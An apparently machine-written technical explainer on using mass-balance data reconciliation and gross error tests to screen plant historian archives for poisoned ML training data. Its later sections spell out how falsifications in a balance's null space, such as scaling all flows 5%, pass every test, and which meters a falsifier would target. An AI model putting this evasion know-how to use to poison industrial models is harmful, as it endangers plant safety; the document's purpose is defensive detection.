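# Data reconciliation and gross error detection as screens for falsified training data in process plants

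## Plant archives, balances and falsified training data

Engineers use data reconciliation and gross error detection to check a plant's instruments against one another. Both techniques rely on conservation laws. Whatever mass or energy enters a piece of equipment must leave it, accumulate in it or react, so the surrounding meters' readings must add up to within their precision. When they do not, data reconciliation finds the smallest adjustment, weighted by each meter's precision, that makes them add up. Gross error detection tests whether the discrepancy is too large for ordinary measurement noise to explain. The process industries have used reconciliation since the early 1960s, mostly to get consistent production figures and find faulty meters.

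The same techniques may also help detect falsified training data. Plants now train machine-learning models on years of archived sensor readings, and someone who wanted to mislead such a model could falsify part of the archive, an attack known as poisoning. A false reading that violates a balance should show up in the same tests that detect a broken meter. Whether it does depends on which readings the falsifier could alter and how many other readings can be used to check the same quantity.

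### What a historian stores

In a refinery, paper mill or waterworks, sensors report flows, levels, temperatures and pressures to programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps in response. A separate server, the historian, keeps the record. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021) describes it as holding all the sensor and state data that the controllers collect. The *OT Process Data Historian* entry in MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of cyber defences, also lists events, alerts and alarms. The volume of data is large. The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2017) gives the example of 100 wireless transmitters that each broadcast every six seconds, or 60,000 messages an hour in total.

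The stored value is not always what the instrument measured. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality Over Quantity*, warn that a tag (one named signal in the historian) may hold a value calculated after the control system has filtered or clipped the original. Older data may be distorted by compression that the plant has since switched off, and clocks on equipment from different vendors may disagree. Any of these can cause errors in a balance even when every meter works and nobody has falsified anything.

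### From archive to training set

Engineers train a model only on selected segments of the archive, which are continuous stretches of historian data that suit that model. Three kinds of model matter here.

A soft sensor estimates a quantity that the plant cannot easily measure online, such as the composition of a product, from quantities that it can. According to Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, soft sensing is the area where machine learning is most established in industrial practice, although only 13 of the 534 publications they counted reported industrial use. The laboratory typically analyses a sample once per eight-hour shift or once a day, and the model learns to predict the result from plant readings taken around the same time. With one sample a day, a year yields 365 examples, and a week of falsified data affects about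 2% of them. If the estimates stay accurate, the plant uses the soft sensor as a measuring device inside a control loop, so an error learned from the archive can cause a valve to move. If the estimates deteriorate, engineers commonly retrain the model on recent data, and each retraining is another chance for false records to enter the training data.

Anomaly detectors learn what normal operation looks like and raise an alarm when the plant departs from it. Many train only on normal data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that contaminating this data distorts what the detector learns as normal, so it may later accept an attack as routine.

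*Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) favours offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control a plant from historic process data alone, because letting a half-trained controller experiment on a chemical plant would be unsafe and expensive. *HOFLON* (2025), a method for start-ups and changes of product grade, uses logs of past runs to learn which actions led to good results and which fall within the safe range defined by past operation. False logs could corrupt either. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) also sees value in testing new controllers on historical data before deployment. If a controller were trained and tested on the same falsified segment, the test would not expose the problem.

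In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance tells operators to control who can modify the plant data used for AI models and to guard against deliberate or accidental poisoning of that data.

Continuous plants run at steady state most of the time, and steady-state data contain little information about how the plant responds to change. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) describes modelling an oil well from historical data alone, which required special care to find windows that showed the well's dynamics. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) joins separate archive segments from a gas turbine to get enough information for one model. Engineers may therefore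 train a model on a few short segments from years of data, and a falsifier who altered those segments would influence the model far more than their length suggests.

Existing data cleaning offers limited protection against falsified values. Lawrence and colleagues report that the usual practice is to delete samples containing outliers, and a common rule discards values more than three standard deviations from the mean, so a false value inside the normal range passes. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to check that mass and energy balances close, and to consider reconciliation and gross error detection where instruments may be faulty. They also note that a model seldom needs both of two duplicate temperature sensors. Dropping one is sensible for the model, but the duplicate may be what exposes a false reading. A balance screen should therefore run on all the tags before anyone drops those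 the model does not need.

### One tank and two pipes

Take a tank with one pipe in and one pipe out, a flow meter on each pipe, and a level gauge that shows how much liquid the tank holds. No reaction takes place. Over any hour,

inflow − outflow − accumulation = 0.

This is a balance, and it holds exactly for the true quantities. Suppose 50 tonnes enter in an hour, 47 leave, and the contents grow by 3. The instrument readings will differ slightly from these values because every measurement has noise, which is small random variation around the true value. Putting the raw readings into the left-hand side gives the imbalance, the amount by which they fail to satisfy the balance.

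| Readings, in tonnes per hour | Inflow | Outflow | Accumulation | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 50.4 | 46.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Outflow meter reads 5 too low | 50.4 | 41.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Both flow readings lowered by 5 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on each flow and 0.2 on the accumulation, and the three errors are independent, the imbalance has a standard deviation of about 0.7. An imbalance of 0.6 is consistent with noise, but one of 5.6 is more than seven standard deviations from zero, which noise will almost never produce. The second row therefore contains a gross error, an error too large or too systematic to be ordinary noise. The cause here is a biased meter, but a leak or an unmetered bypass pipe would upset the balance in the same way even if every instrument were accurate.

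The check works only because the tank has one more measurement than it needs, a surplus called redundancy. Any two of the three readings determine what the third should be, so the third can be checked against them. Without the level gauge, almost any pair of flow readings would be plausible, since the tank might be filling or emptying. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) notes that all methods of gross error detection need redundancy. The amount of redundancy varies within a plant. According to documentation from AVEVA, which sells reconciliation software, a site may be able to check its overall material balance but lack the instruments to check some of the balances inside it.

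### A broken meter and a falsifier

The third row of the table shows the difference between the old use of the method and the proposed new one. Both flow readings are wrong by 5 tonnes an hour, the same error as the bad meter in the second row, but the imbalance is unchanged. This is a consistent falsification, meaning a coordinated change to several readings that leaves every imbalance the same.

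Errors from faulty meters usually leave an imbalance because they tend to arise independently. *Maximizing information from chemical engineering data sets* (Thebelt, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) traces bad plant data to causes such as ageing sensors, coke deposits and failures in transmission or storage. Coke on an outflow meter, for example, shifts its reading by an amount that does not depend on the inflow meter. Two faults could cancel by accident, and a shared cause such as a wrong clock can disturb several readings at once. A falsifier, however, can look at the other readings first and choose errors that fit them. *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies* (2020) also distinguishes faults that follow physical laws from attacks by an intelligent adversary, and concludes that conventional fault diagnosis needs fundamental generalisation before it can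 deal with such attacks.

Kravchik and colleagues argue that redundant sensors protect against faults but not against targeted attacks, because related sensors tend to share a location, a level of protection and a supplier, so an attacker who can reach one can reach the rest. This applies to two gauges on the same tank, but less well when the second reading comes from elsewhere. If the outflow meter in the example belonged to a customer who kept a separate record, lowering the inflow reading alone would produce an imbalance of −4.4. The falsifier could still hide it by altering the level gauge so that the tank appeared to lose 2 tonnes in the hour instead of gaining 3. If the falsifier could not alter the level gauge either, the imbalance would remain. A trusted measurement is one that the falsifier is assumed unable to alter. Screening depends on how many trusted measurements enter a balance,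 which may be far fewer than the number of instruments.

A large imbalance also does not show whether the error was deliberate. NIST, the US standards institute, notes in a guide for manufacturers that a sensor malfunction can leave corrupted values in databases and logs, and that authorised staff compromise data by accident as well as on purpose. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that mistaking a fault for an attack, or the reverse, can lead to the wrong corrective action and make the damage worse. In training data, a faulty meter makes one tag suspect until somebody recalibrates it, but if someone falsified the readings, everything else that person could have changed is suspect too, including segments that passed the test.

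### At the sensor or in the archive

A falsifier can manipulate sensor data or modify data in the historian. NIST treats detecting the first and protecting against the second as separate test scenarios.

In sensor-side falsification, the false value enters at the instrument, before the controller reads it. Kravchik and colleagues study an attacker who can spoof sensor readings but cannot get into the protected network behind the controller, so the controller and the anomaly detector receive the same false values. The controller then acts on those values and changes the physical process. In archive-side falsification, somebody alters the stored record afterwards. Ozbek and colleagues include this route, through a compromised historian, among the ways training data can be corrupted without any change to the running process.

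A tank shows the difference between a faulty gauge and an edited record. Its inflow and outflow are both 50 tonnes an hour, and a controller holds the level steady by adjusting the outlet valve. In the first case, the level gauge begins to overstate the contents by a further 3 tonnes every hour. The controller opens the valve to keep the reported level constant, so the outflow rises to 53 and the tank slowly drains. The historian records 50 in, 53 out and no accumulation, so the imbalance (inflow minus outflow minus accumulation) is −3. In the second case, the gauge is accurate and the tank is steady, but someone later rewrites the stored level so that it rises by 3 tonnes over an hour. The historian then shows 50 in, 50 out and an accumulation of 3, which also gives an imbalance of −3.

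The two cases look the same in the mass balance, but the valve record might distinguish them. In the first, the tank is emptying, and the valve moved as it should for the level the controller received. In the second, nothing happened in the tank, yet the stored level climbs for an hour while the controller, which should prevent this, does nothing. A screen that also compares the controller's actions with its recorded inputs might therefore catch an edit to the archive that the mass balance alone would miss.

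Values falsified at the sensor must stay plausible while the plant responds to them, and nearby meters that have not been tampered with record that response. In the archive, the falsifier can wait until the day's results are known and then edit as many tags as their access allows. However, laboratory results, shift logs and maintenance records may be stored in other systems, and editing the archive does not change them.

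Some bad training data contains no false readings. Ozbek and colleagues also consider records from an attack period that enter the "normal" archive because a label is missing or the time window is misaligned. If the instruments read correctly during the attack, those records satisfy every balance, so a balance screen does not flag them.

### Three questions to ask of a screen

The first question is whether the screen flags the segment. Detection power measures this as the probability that a test flags a falsification of a given size, but it means little without the false alarm rate. A test that wrongly flags 5% of clean hours would flag about 438 hours in a clean year, and someone would have to investigate or discard them.

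The second question is whether the screen can identify which reading is false. In the tank example it cannot, because an imbalance of 5.6 could come from an outflow reading that is too low, an inflow reading that is too high, or a level gauge that understates the rise. A second balance around the next piece of equipment downstream would help, because it would use the same outflow meter. If both balances failed by matching amounts, that would point to the shared meter. This inference can be wrong when someone is falsifying data, because two false readings that agree with each other may make a correct third reading look false.

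The last question is whether removing or correcting the segment protects the model, which does not follow from a yes to the other two. Reconciliation can spread an error to correct measurements. With the noise levels assumed above, reconciling the second row of the table gives an inflow of 47.8, an outflow of 44.4 and an accumulation of 3.4. The balance now closes, but the outflow is still about 2.6 too low and the inflow, which was correct, is now about 2.2 too low. Removing the segment avoids this but may discard one of the few periods in which the plant changed state. The size of an imbalance also does not measure the harm to a model. A shift too small to flag might still matter if it recurs in every training segment, while a large shift in a tag that the model ignores may have no effect. Some of the data used to train a soft sensor, such as a laboratory figure for the vapour pressure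 of gasoline, may not enter any mass or energy balance that can be written for the plant.

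## How reconciliation and gross error tests work

Reconciliation turned the tank's faulty readings into 47.8, 44.4 and 3.4 tonnes an hour by dividing the raw imbalance of 5.6 among the three instruments in proportion to their noise variances (the squares of their standard deviations). The variances are 0.25 for each flow meter and 0.04 for the accumulation, or 0.54 in all. Reconciliation therefore adjusts each flow by 0.25/0.54 of the imbalance, about 2.6 tonnes an hour, and the accumulation by the remaining 0.4. It takes no account of which instrument is actually wrong. It moves the least precise readings furthest because, if every error is ordinary noise, they are the most likely to be far off.

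### Reconciling a whole network

For a plant with many units, the same calculation uses matrices. Let y be the list of meter readings and x the list of true flows. The balances form a matrix A with one row for each unit and one column for each stream. An entry is +1 if the stream enters the unit, −1 if it leaves and 0 otherwise. At steady state nothing accumulates, so the true flows satisfy Ax = 0. The readings are y = x + e, where the noise e has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of each meter's error, and the other entries measure how much two meters' errors vary together.

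Reconciliation finds the flows x that minimise

(y − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − x), subject to Ax = 0.

When the meters' errors are independent, this is the sum of the squared adjustments, each divided by that meter's variance. The method is therefore a form of weighted least squares. To solve it, introduce a vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, one for each balance. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives x̂ = y − ΣAᵀλ. The reconciled flows x̂ must balance, so Ay = AΣAᵀλ, and solving for λ gives

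x̂ = y − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹Ay.

Here w = Ay is the list of imbalances, and V = AΣAᵀ is their covariance matrix. With a single balance, the formula reduces to the sharing rule used for the tank. Özyurt and Pike (2004), in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection*, trace the first solution of the steady-state problem to a 1961 article by Kuehn and Davidson on computer control of plants.

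Few plants meter every pipe. Engineers can eliminate an unmeasured flow by writing a single balance around the two units it connects. In matrix terms, they multiply the balances by a matrix that cancels the columns of the unmeasured flows, then apply the same formula to what remains. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks* (Tamhane and Mah, 1985) gives an example with ten units, ten measured flows and six unmeasured ones. The ten balances shrink to five, and one of the measured flows drops out, so a falsifier could change that reading by any amount without affecting any test.

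The formula also treats Σ as known, but engineers have to estimate it from plant data. For a sulphuric acid plant, Özyurt and Pike used standard deviations based on 61 sets of readings from 11 consecutive days. If some of the readings behind such an estimate are false, the meters may look noisier than they are, which would make every test based on Σ less sensitive. The steady-state assumption can also cause false alarms, because correct readings will look like a gross error if a tank is filling and the balance has no term for accumulation. Dynamic reconciliation adds that term but makes the model more complicated. The balances themselves must also be right, with every leak and bypass accounted for.

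When a hot and a cold stream of water mix without losing heat, and heat capacity is constant, the energy balance is F₁T₁ + F₂T₂ = F₃T₃, where F is flow and T is temperature. Each term multiplies two measured quantities, so the balance is nonlinear and no fixed matrix A can express it. The effect of a false temperature reading also depends on how the plant was running. A temperature reading that is false by one degree changes its term by 50 when the flow is 50 tonnes an hour, but by only 10 when the flow is 10. Software usually replaces the balance with a linear approximation near the current estimate, reconciles, and repeats until the answer settles, or it passes the whole problem to a nonlinear optimiser. The tests' probabilities are then only approximate.

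### Four tests of the imbalances

If all the errors are normally distributed noise, the imbalances w are also normal, with mean zero and covariance V. Each standard test measures how far the observed imbalances depart from this distribution. In the table, aⱼ is the column of A for meter j, and f is the pattern of imbalances that a suspected fault would cause.

| Test | Statistic | What a high value points to |
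|---|---|---|
| Global | wᵀV⁻¹w | An error somewhere in the network |
| Nodal | wᵢ / √Vᵢᵢ | Balance i |
| Measurement | aⱼᵀV⁻¹w / √(aⱼᵀV⁻¹aⱼ) | Meter j |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | (fᵀV⁻¹w)² / (fᵀV⁻¹f) | The fault with pattern f |

The global statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when there are no gross errors, with one degree of freedom for each independent balance. A value above the distribution's upper 5% point indicates a gross error but doesn't show which reading contains it. In 1965 Ripps proposed locating the error by deleting a suspect reading, treating that flow as unmeasured, and recalculating the statistic. If the statistic falls sharply, the deleted reading probably contained the error.

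Reilly and Carpani introduced the nodal test in 1963. It checks each balance separately, which narrows the search to the meters around one unit, or to a leak there. The method assumes that the errors around a unit do not cancel, but a falsifier can choose values that make them cancel.

Mah and Tamhane's 1982 measurement test checks each meter directly. When the meters' errors are independent, the test statistic is the adjustment that reconciliation makes to a reading, divided by the standard deviation that adjustment would have if there were only noise. Tamhane showed that the test has optimal properties for finding a single gross error. Testing every meter creates more chances for a false alarm, so the limit has to be higher than for a single test. With four meters and a 5% chance of any false alarm, the limit is 2.49 standard deviations instead of 1.96.

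Narasimhan and Mah (1987), in *Generalized likelihood ratio method for gross error identification*, added an estimate of the error's size. Each candidate fault has a pattern f. For a biased meter, f is the meter's column of A, and for a leak, it is an imbalance at one unit only. For each candidate, the method calculates the size that best explains the imbalances, fᵀV⁻¹w / (fᵀV⁻¹f), and how much the fit improves. The candidate with the largest improvement is the most likely fault. The method can't distinguish candidates that share a pattern. For example, if the only balances are for total mass, a leak from a unit has the same pattern as a biased meter on a pipe that carries product from that unit out of the plant.

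For a single biased meter, the likelihood ratio statistic equals both the square of the measurement statistic and the drop in the global statistic when engineers delete that meter. Maquin and Ragot (1991) proved this in *Comparison of gross errors detection methods in process data*. Running all three tests on an archive therefore adds no power to detect a single false meter.

### A worked example with four streams

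Tamhane and Mah apply the tests to data that Ripps published in 1965. Two streams enter a process unit and two leave. Each stream contains the same three chemical components, in proportions assumed to be known exactly, so there is one balance for each component. Flows are in thousands of pound-moles per hour.

| Stream | Reading | Noise (standard deviation) | Reconciled flow | Size of measurement statistic |
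|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in | 0.1858 | 0.017 | 0.168 | 1.08 |
| 2, in | 4.7935 | 0.050 | 4.859 | 2.73 |
| 3, out | 1.2295 | 0.024 | 1.173 | 2.62 |
| 4, out | 3.8800 | 0.200 | 3.854 | 0.13 |

The global statistic is 8.455, which is above the 5% limit of 7.815 for three balances, so the test indicates a gross error. The measurement test points to streams 2 and 3, the only ones with statistics above 2.49. The reading for stream 2 is lower than its reconciled value, and the one for stream 3 is higher.

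One false meter can produce two high statistics. In this unit, the three balances fix the ratio of the flows at 1 : 29 : 7 : 23, but not their scale. A false reading on stream 2 alone therefore puts stream 3 out of proportion too, and shifts stream 3's statistic by 89% as much as stream 2's. Deleting stream 2 lowers the global statistic to 0.964, and deleting stream 3 lowers it to 1.570, both well under the new limit of 5.99. Either the meter on stream 2 reads about 0.28 too low or the one on stream 3 reads about 0.07 too high. The first explanation fits only slightly better, and Tamhane and Mah leave the decision to the process engineer.

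The nodal test detects no gross errors, since its three statistics (0.47, 0.24 and 1.26) are all below the limit of about 2.39. Tamhane and Mah attribute this to errors in streams 2 and 3 that approximately cancel. Nodal tests can miss cancelling errors, but that does not explain this case. The paper's adjusted flows, calculated after deleting both suspect readings, do not balance, with 4.80 entering the unit and 4.98 leaving. Correcting the calculation gives 4.995 for stream 2 and 1.206 for stream 3. By those figures, the inflow meter reads too low and the outflow meter too high, so their errors add in the balance instead of cancelling.

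The more likely cause is noise in the stream 4 meter, which has by far the largest standard deviation and contributes 63% to 95% of the noise variance in each component balance. The other tests combine the balances in a way that removes most of that noise. For example, streams 2 and 3 should be in the ratio 29 to 7, or 4.14, but their readings give 3.90. That comparison does not involve stream 4, and the gap is 2.7 standard deviations.

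Using only the total mass balance weakens the screen much further. All four streams then have the same measurement statistic, 0.625, which is far below any limit. As with the tank, even a high value would not show which meter was at fault. Tamhane and Mah show that larger networks have the same problem. With only total mass balances, any two streams that connect the same two units, or the same unit and the outside world, always have equal statistics. Component balances break such ties, but they also depend on compositions, which in a real plant come from analysers or a laboratory and may be wrong.

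Physical limits can sometimes show which of two equally suspect measurements is wrong. In Tamhane and Mah's larger example, an ammonia plant, the hydrogen measurements in the feed and in the unreacted gas after the separator both have a statistic of 3.92. Deleting either lowers the global statistic from 15.78 to 0.29. However, if engineers delete the separator gas measurement and calculate that flow from the remaining data, five hydrogen flows come out negative, which is impossible. The remaining suspect is the feed measurement, which reads 89 moles a second, while the other data imply 98.

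The same example shows how an incomplete model weakens the tests. A splitter in the plant divides a gas mixture into two streams of identical composition. Leaving out the equations for this constraint reduces the global statistic to 0.08, and every test passes on the same measurements. One calculated hydrogen flow is still negative, so a screen should check for impossible values as well as large statistics.

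### How large a false reading must be

The four-stream data also show how much someone could falsify a reading before a test is likely to detect it. If someone adds a bias b to one reading and leaves the others unchanged, the measurement statistic for that meter has a mean of b√(aⱼᵀV⁻¹aⱼ) and a standard deviation of 1. When this mean equals the limit of 2.49, the statistic has an even chance of exceeding the limit.

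For stream 2 the square root is 9.64, so the bias that gives even odds of detection is 2.49/9.64 = 0.258, or 5.4% of the reading. For stream 1 the square root is 58.6, so the bias is 0.0425, or 23% of the reading. The table also includes the other two streams and the larger biases needed for 90% detection power.

| Stream | Noise, % of reading | Bias for 50% power | Bias for 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
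| 1 | 9.1% | 23% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 13% | 20% |

These figures are for a single snapshot and one false meter. The global test does about as well, with a power of 53% against the 0.258 bias on stream 2. The nodal test does worse because that bias raises its largest statistic to 1.7 on average, well below the limit.

A precise meter can be hard to check. On stream 2, a bias has an even chance of detection only when it is more than five times the meter's standard deviation, compared with about two and a half to three times on the other streams. Stream 2 has the most precise meter of the four relative to its flow, so it can only be checked against less precise readings. Detection is harder still with the total mass balance alone, where a bias on any stream must reach 0.41 to have an even chance of detection. That is 8.5% of the flow in stream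 2 but 220% of the flow in stream 1, so the stream 1 reading could triple and the error would still have less than an even chance of detection.

Averaging readings over a segment makes smaller biases detectable. Tamhane and Mah describe plants that record data every one to five minutes and average them over periods such as an hour. If the noise in successive readings is independent, averaging N of them divides both the noise's standard deviation and the detectable bias by √N. Averaging an hour of one-minute readings would then cut the even-odds bias from 5.4% to 0.7% on stream 2 and from 23% to 3% on stream 1.

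In practice the gain is smaller, because noise tends to persist from one reading to the next. If readings a minute apart have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps, an hour of data is equivalent to fewer than four independent readings. The figure for stream 2 then falls only to 2.8%. Tamhane and Mah list the treatment of correlated readings among the field's unsolved problems. The plant is also less likely to hold steady over a longer averaging period.

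Calibration sets a firmer limit, because every meter has some constant error left over from it that averaging does not reduce. Llanos, Sánchez and Maronna make the general point in *Robust Estimators for Data Reconciliation* (2015) that a larger sample reduces variance but not bias. If the calibration errors of all four meters have standard deviations half as large as the noise in a single reading, the even-odds bias on stream 2 is 2.8% after an hour of independent readings and never falls below 2.7%, however long the segment.

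If calibration error is left out of Σ, each meter has a 53% chance of exceeding the limit even when nothing is falsified, and the calculation gives 0.7%, which makes the screen look far more sensitive than it is. Subtracting an earlier period's average imbalance removes constant calibration errors, but also any falsification already present in that period.

### Why reconciled values should not replace raw data

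In the tank example, reconciliation spread the error from one false reading into a correct one, which chemical engineers call smearing. In the four-stream example, the reconciled flows always keep the ratio 1 : 29 : 7 : 23, and their scale depends largely on the reading for stream 2, which is the most precise relative to its flow. If someone raises that reading by 5.4%, all four reconciled flows rise by about 4.1%, even though the other three meters were correct. The test has only a 50% chance of flagging anything.

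The damage depends on which meter is falsified. Raising the reading for stream 1 by 23% is just as likely to be detected, but it changes the reconciled flows by only 0.2%, so reconciliation repairs the data almost completely. This is because the calculation gives that small, noisy stream very little influence. A falsifier would do more damage to a reconciled training set by altering the plant's best meter.

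Replacing the archive's raw values with reconciled ones also destroys the evidence the tests use. The reconciled values satisfy every balance exactly, so all four tests would return zero on them, and nobody could rerun the screen later with better noise estimates or an extra balance. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* treats the removal of gross errors as a condition for valid reconciliation. For training data, it is safer to keep the raw readings, store the adjustments beside them and use the adjustments to decide which segments to trust. Once a segment has passed, a model may still benefit from reconciled inputs because they contain less random noise, but the segment could still have a bias too small to detect.

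### Robust estimators

Changing the function that reconciliation minimises can limit smearing. Least squares penalises the square of each adjustment, so a reading's influence on the result grows in proportion to its distance from the fit. Robust estimators reduce the influence of distant readings. The Cauchy function, for example, replaces the squared adjustment with a logarithm. In Özyurt and Pike's version, a reading ten standard deviations from the fit has an influence of about 0.5, compared with 10 under least squares.

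Özyurt and Pike compared eight methods: six robust estimators, ordinary weighted least squares, and a modified iterative measurement test, which repeatedly runs the measurement test and deals with the readings it flags. They tuned the robust estimators to lose the same small amount of accuracy on clean data, then simulated hundreds of sets of readings for each process. Half of the simulated noise came from a heavy-tailed distribution, so the tests' usual assumption of normal noise did not hold. The table gives the average share of the total measurement error that each of four of the methods removed.

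| Process | Least squares | Iterative measurement test | Cauchy | Contaminated normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ripps's four streams | 68% | 74% | 78% | 75% |
| Steam network, 28 flows | 41% | 56% | 53% | 46% |
| Heat exchanger network | 4% | 3% | 15% | 31% |
| Sulphuric acid plant | 64% | 72% | 76% | 71% |

The robust methods usually beat least squares, and the Cauchy function did so on all four processes, but the margin was often modest. Heat exchanger data were the hardest to correct, and Hampel's robust method left them with 22% more error on average than the raw readings. *Robust data reconciliation and gross error detection in industrial heat exchanger networks* (Acerbi, 2020) later tested six robust estimators on heat exchangers and found that the Welsch function gave the best balance between correcting data and detecting errors.

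On the simulated sulphuric acid plant, which had 43 measured variables and six or seven gross errors in a typical run, the robust methods helped mainly by flagging fewer correct readings. Least squares found 88% of the errors but also flagged 6.7 correct readings per run. The Cauchy function with a stricter cut-off found 85% of the errors and flagged 2.6 correct readings, while the iterative test found 84% and flagged 3.1.

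Özyurt and Pike also ran the methods on real readings from the same plant, taken in June 1997. At one steady state, the methods flagged between 3 and 16 of the 43 readings, depending on the estimator and the cut-off. Four of the suspect readings were flows that the plant calculated from the same compressor pressure and turbine speed, so one bad instrument could have made all four wrong.

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push its estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Least squares has a breakdown point close to zero because a single bad reading is enough. No estimator's breakdown point can exceed 50%, so two false readings could make any method fail in the four-stream example.

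In the 2015 comparison, Llanos and colleagues tested five newer robust strategies on the same 28-flow steam network, running ten thousand simulated trials per case. A simple two-step method did well and needed the least computation. It first takes a robust average of each meter's last ten readings, which discounts isolated spikes, then reconciles those averages with a function that limits the influence of large adjustments. Its accuracy hardly changed as the spikes grew larger.

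Falsified segments are unlikely to look like isolated spikes. *Classification of Systematic Measurement Errors within the Framework of Robust Data Reconciliation* (Llanos, Sánchez and Maronna, 2017) compared isolated spikes with sustained errors, using five robust estimators on a network of seven streams and windows of 20 readings. With noise alone, the mean squared error of the reconciled flows, in units of each meter's variance, was 0.031. It rose only to 0.036 when each reading had a 5% chance of an added error of ten standard deviations. When a similar number of bad readings came as biases or drifts lasting 100 intervals, it rose to 0.514, with almost no difference between the estimators. Errors that long can fill most of a window with false readings, which makes its robust average false too.

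Their remedy is to test each reading after reconciliation and declare a sensor faulty when four in a row exceed the limit. The program then substitutes values based on the last reconciled state before the fault, plus simulated noise, until it can estimate the bias or somebody repairs the sensor. This keeps a control system running on plausible numbers. In an archive, the substitutes would show none of the plant's real changes during the fault, so engineers should mark them and leave them out of training. The method also needs a correct state from before the fault, which the record won't contain if it starts after the false readings begin.

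## Which falsified values pass every balance

Every test described so far depends on the readings only through the imbalances, w = Ay, so it gives the same result for any two sets of readings with the same imbalances. To avoid detection, a falsifier must therefore change the readings without changing w.

### Changes that leave the imbalances alone

Let d list the change to each reading. The imbalances become

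A(y + d) = Ay + Ad,

so they stay the same exactly when Ad = 0. The set of all such d is called the null space of A, and every d in it except zero is a consistent falsification. The covariance V depends on A and Σ but not on the readings, so all four test statistics stay the same too, whatever the size of d.

Reconciliation then makes the same adjustments as before, so the whole falsification d passes into the reconciled flows, which move from x̂ to x̂ + d. Robust estimators don't help, because they also work on the adjustments, and the adjustments that best fitted the true readings fit the false ones equally well.

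No test of the same balances can detect a change d that lies in the null space of A. If the true flows x satisfy Ax = 0, so do the flows x + d, and the false readings therefore describe another state in which the plant could have been running. A change outside the null space shifts the average imbalance, and the global test will flag the change if it is large enough.

The balances of the four-stream unit fix the ratios of its flows but not their scale, so the null space is a single direction, in which all four flows change by the same percentage. The table shows each reading plus 5% of the matching reconciled flow, in thousands of pound-moles per hour.

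| Stream | Reading | 5% of reconciled flow | Falsified reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in | 0.1858 | 0.0084 | 0.1942 |
| 2, in | 4.7935 | 0.2430 | 5.0365 |
| 3, out | 1.2295 | 0.0587 | 1.2882 |
| 4, out | 3.8800 | 0.1927 | 4.0727 |

The change leaves the three component imbalances at −0.0672, −0.0059 and −0.0571. The global statistic is still 8.455, and the measurement test still flags streams 2 and 3. Adding 50% would not alter these results. By contrast, a bias of 5.4% on stream 2 alone has an even chance of being detected.

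The falsifier doesn't need to be very exact. Multiplying the raw readings by 1.05 also multiplies their noise, which raises the global statistic by about 10%. The statistic averages 3 for an unaltered snapshot of this unit, so it would average 3.3 for the scaled readings, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

The harm depends on the model. A model that predicts the ratio of product to feed would still learn the correct ratio from the falsified table, but one that relates throughput to energy use or product quality would learn the relationship at the wrong scale.

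The falsifier has more freedom when there are fewer balances. The number of independent directions in the null space equals the number of measured flows minus the number of independent balances. With only its total mass balance, the four-stream unit would have three directions, and most combinations of them would change the ratios as well as the scale. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (Narasimhan and Bhatt, 2015) uses a network of six flows and four balances, which leaves two directions. One raises every flow on the route from the inlet to the outlet by the same amount, and the other does the same around a recycle loop.

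Energy balances have similar gaps. In the mixing example, F₁T₁ + F₂T₂ = F₃T₃, someone could add two degrees to all three temperatures. The energy imbalance would change by only twice the flow imbalance, F₁ + F₂ − F₃, which is noise in unfalsified data. If the flow imbalance were 0.6 tonnes an hour, the change would be 1.2, while the equation's terms may run into the thousands.

### The same result for power grids

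Control centres for electricity networks use a very similar calculation to estimate the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angle at each bus (a node where lines meet), from meter readings in substations. In the simplified linear model, called the DC power flow model, the readings are z = Hx + e, where x is the state, e is the measurement error, and the matrix H depends on the layout of the grid and the impedance of its lines. Software computes an estimate x̂ of the state by weighted least squares and raises an alarm if the length of the residual z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold.

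Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can add any vector a = Hc to the readings without changing the residual. The estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, so the new residual is

z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

This is the null-space argument in different notation. The columns of H span the states that the grid's equations allow, just as the null space of A contains the flows that the balances allow. For the four-stream unit, H would be the single column 1, 29, 7, 23, and c would be the change in scale.

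An expanded version under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), tested the idea in simulation on five IEEE test systems, which are standard model grids with 9 to 300 buses. In each, altering four meters was enough to create some undetectable error. This was true even of the 300-bus system, which has 1,122 meters. Each bus connects to only a few others, so H is mostly zeros, and its sparsest column has only four nonzero entries. To put a chosen error into one chosen state variable without disturbing the others, the attacker typically had to alter about ten meters.

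Those figures are for an attacker who can choose which meters to control. When Liu and colleagues gave the attacker control of a random 30% of the meters, the attacker could make an undetectable change in about 60% of trials on the 300-bus system but only about 10% on the 118-bus system.

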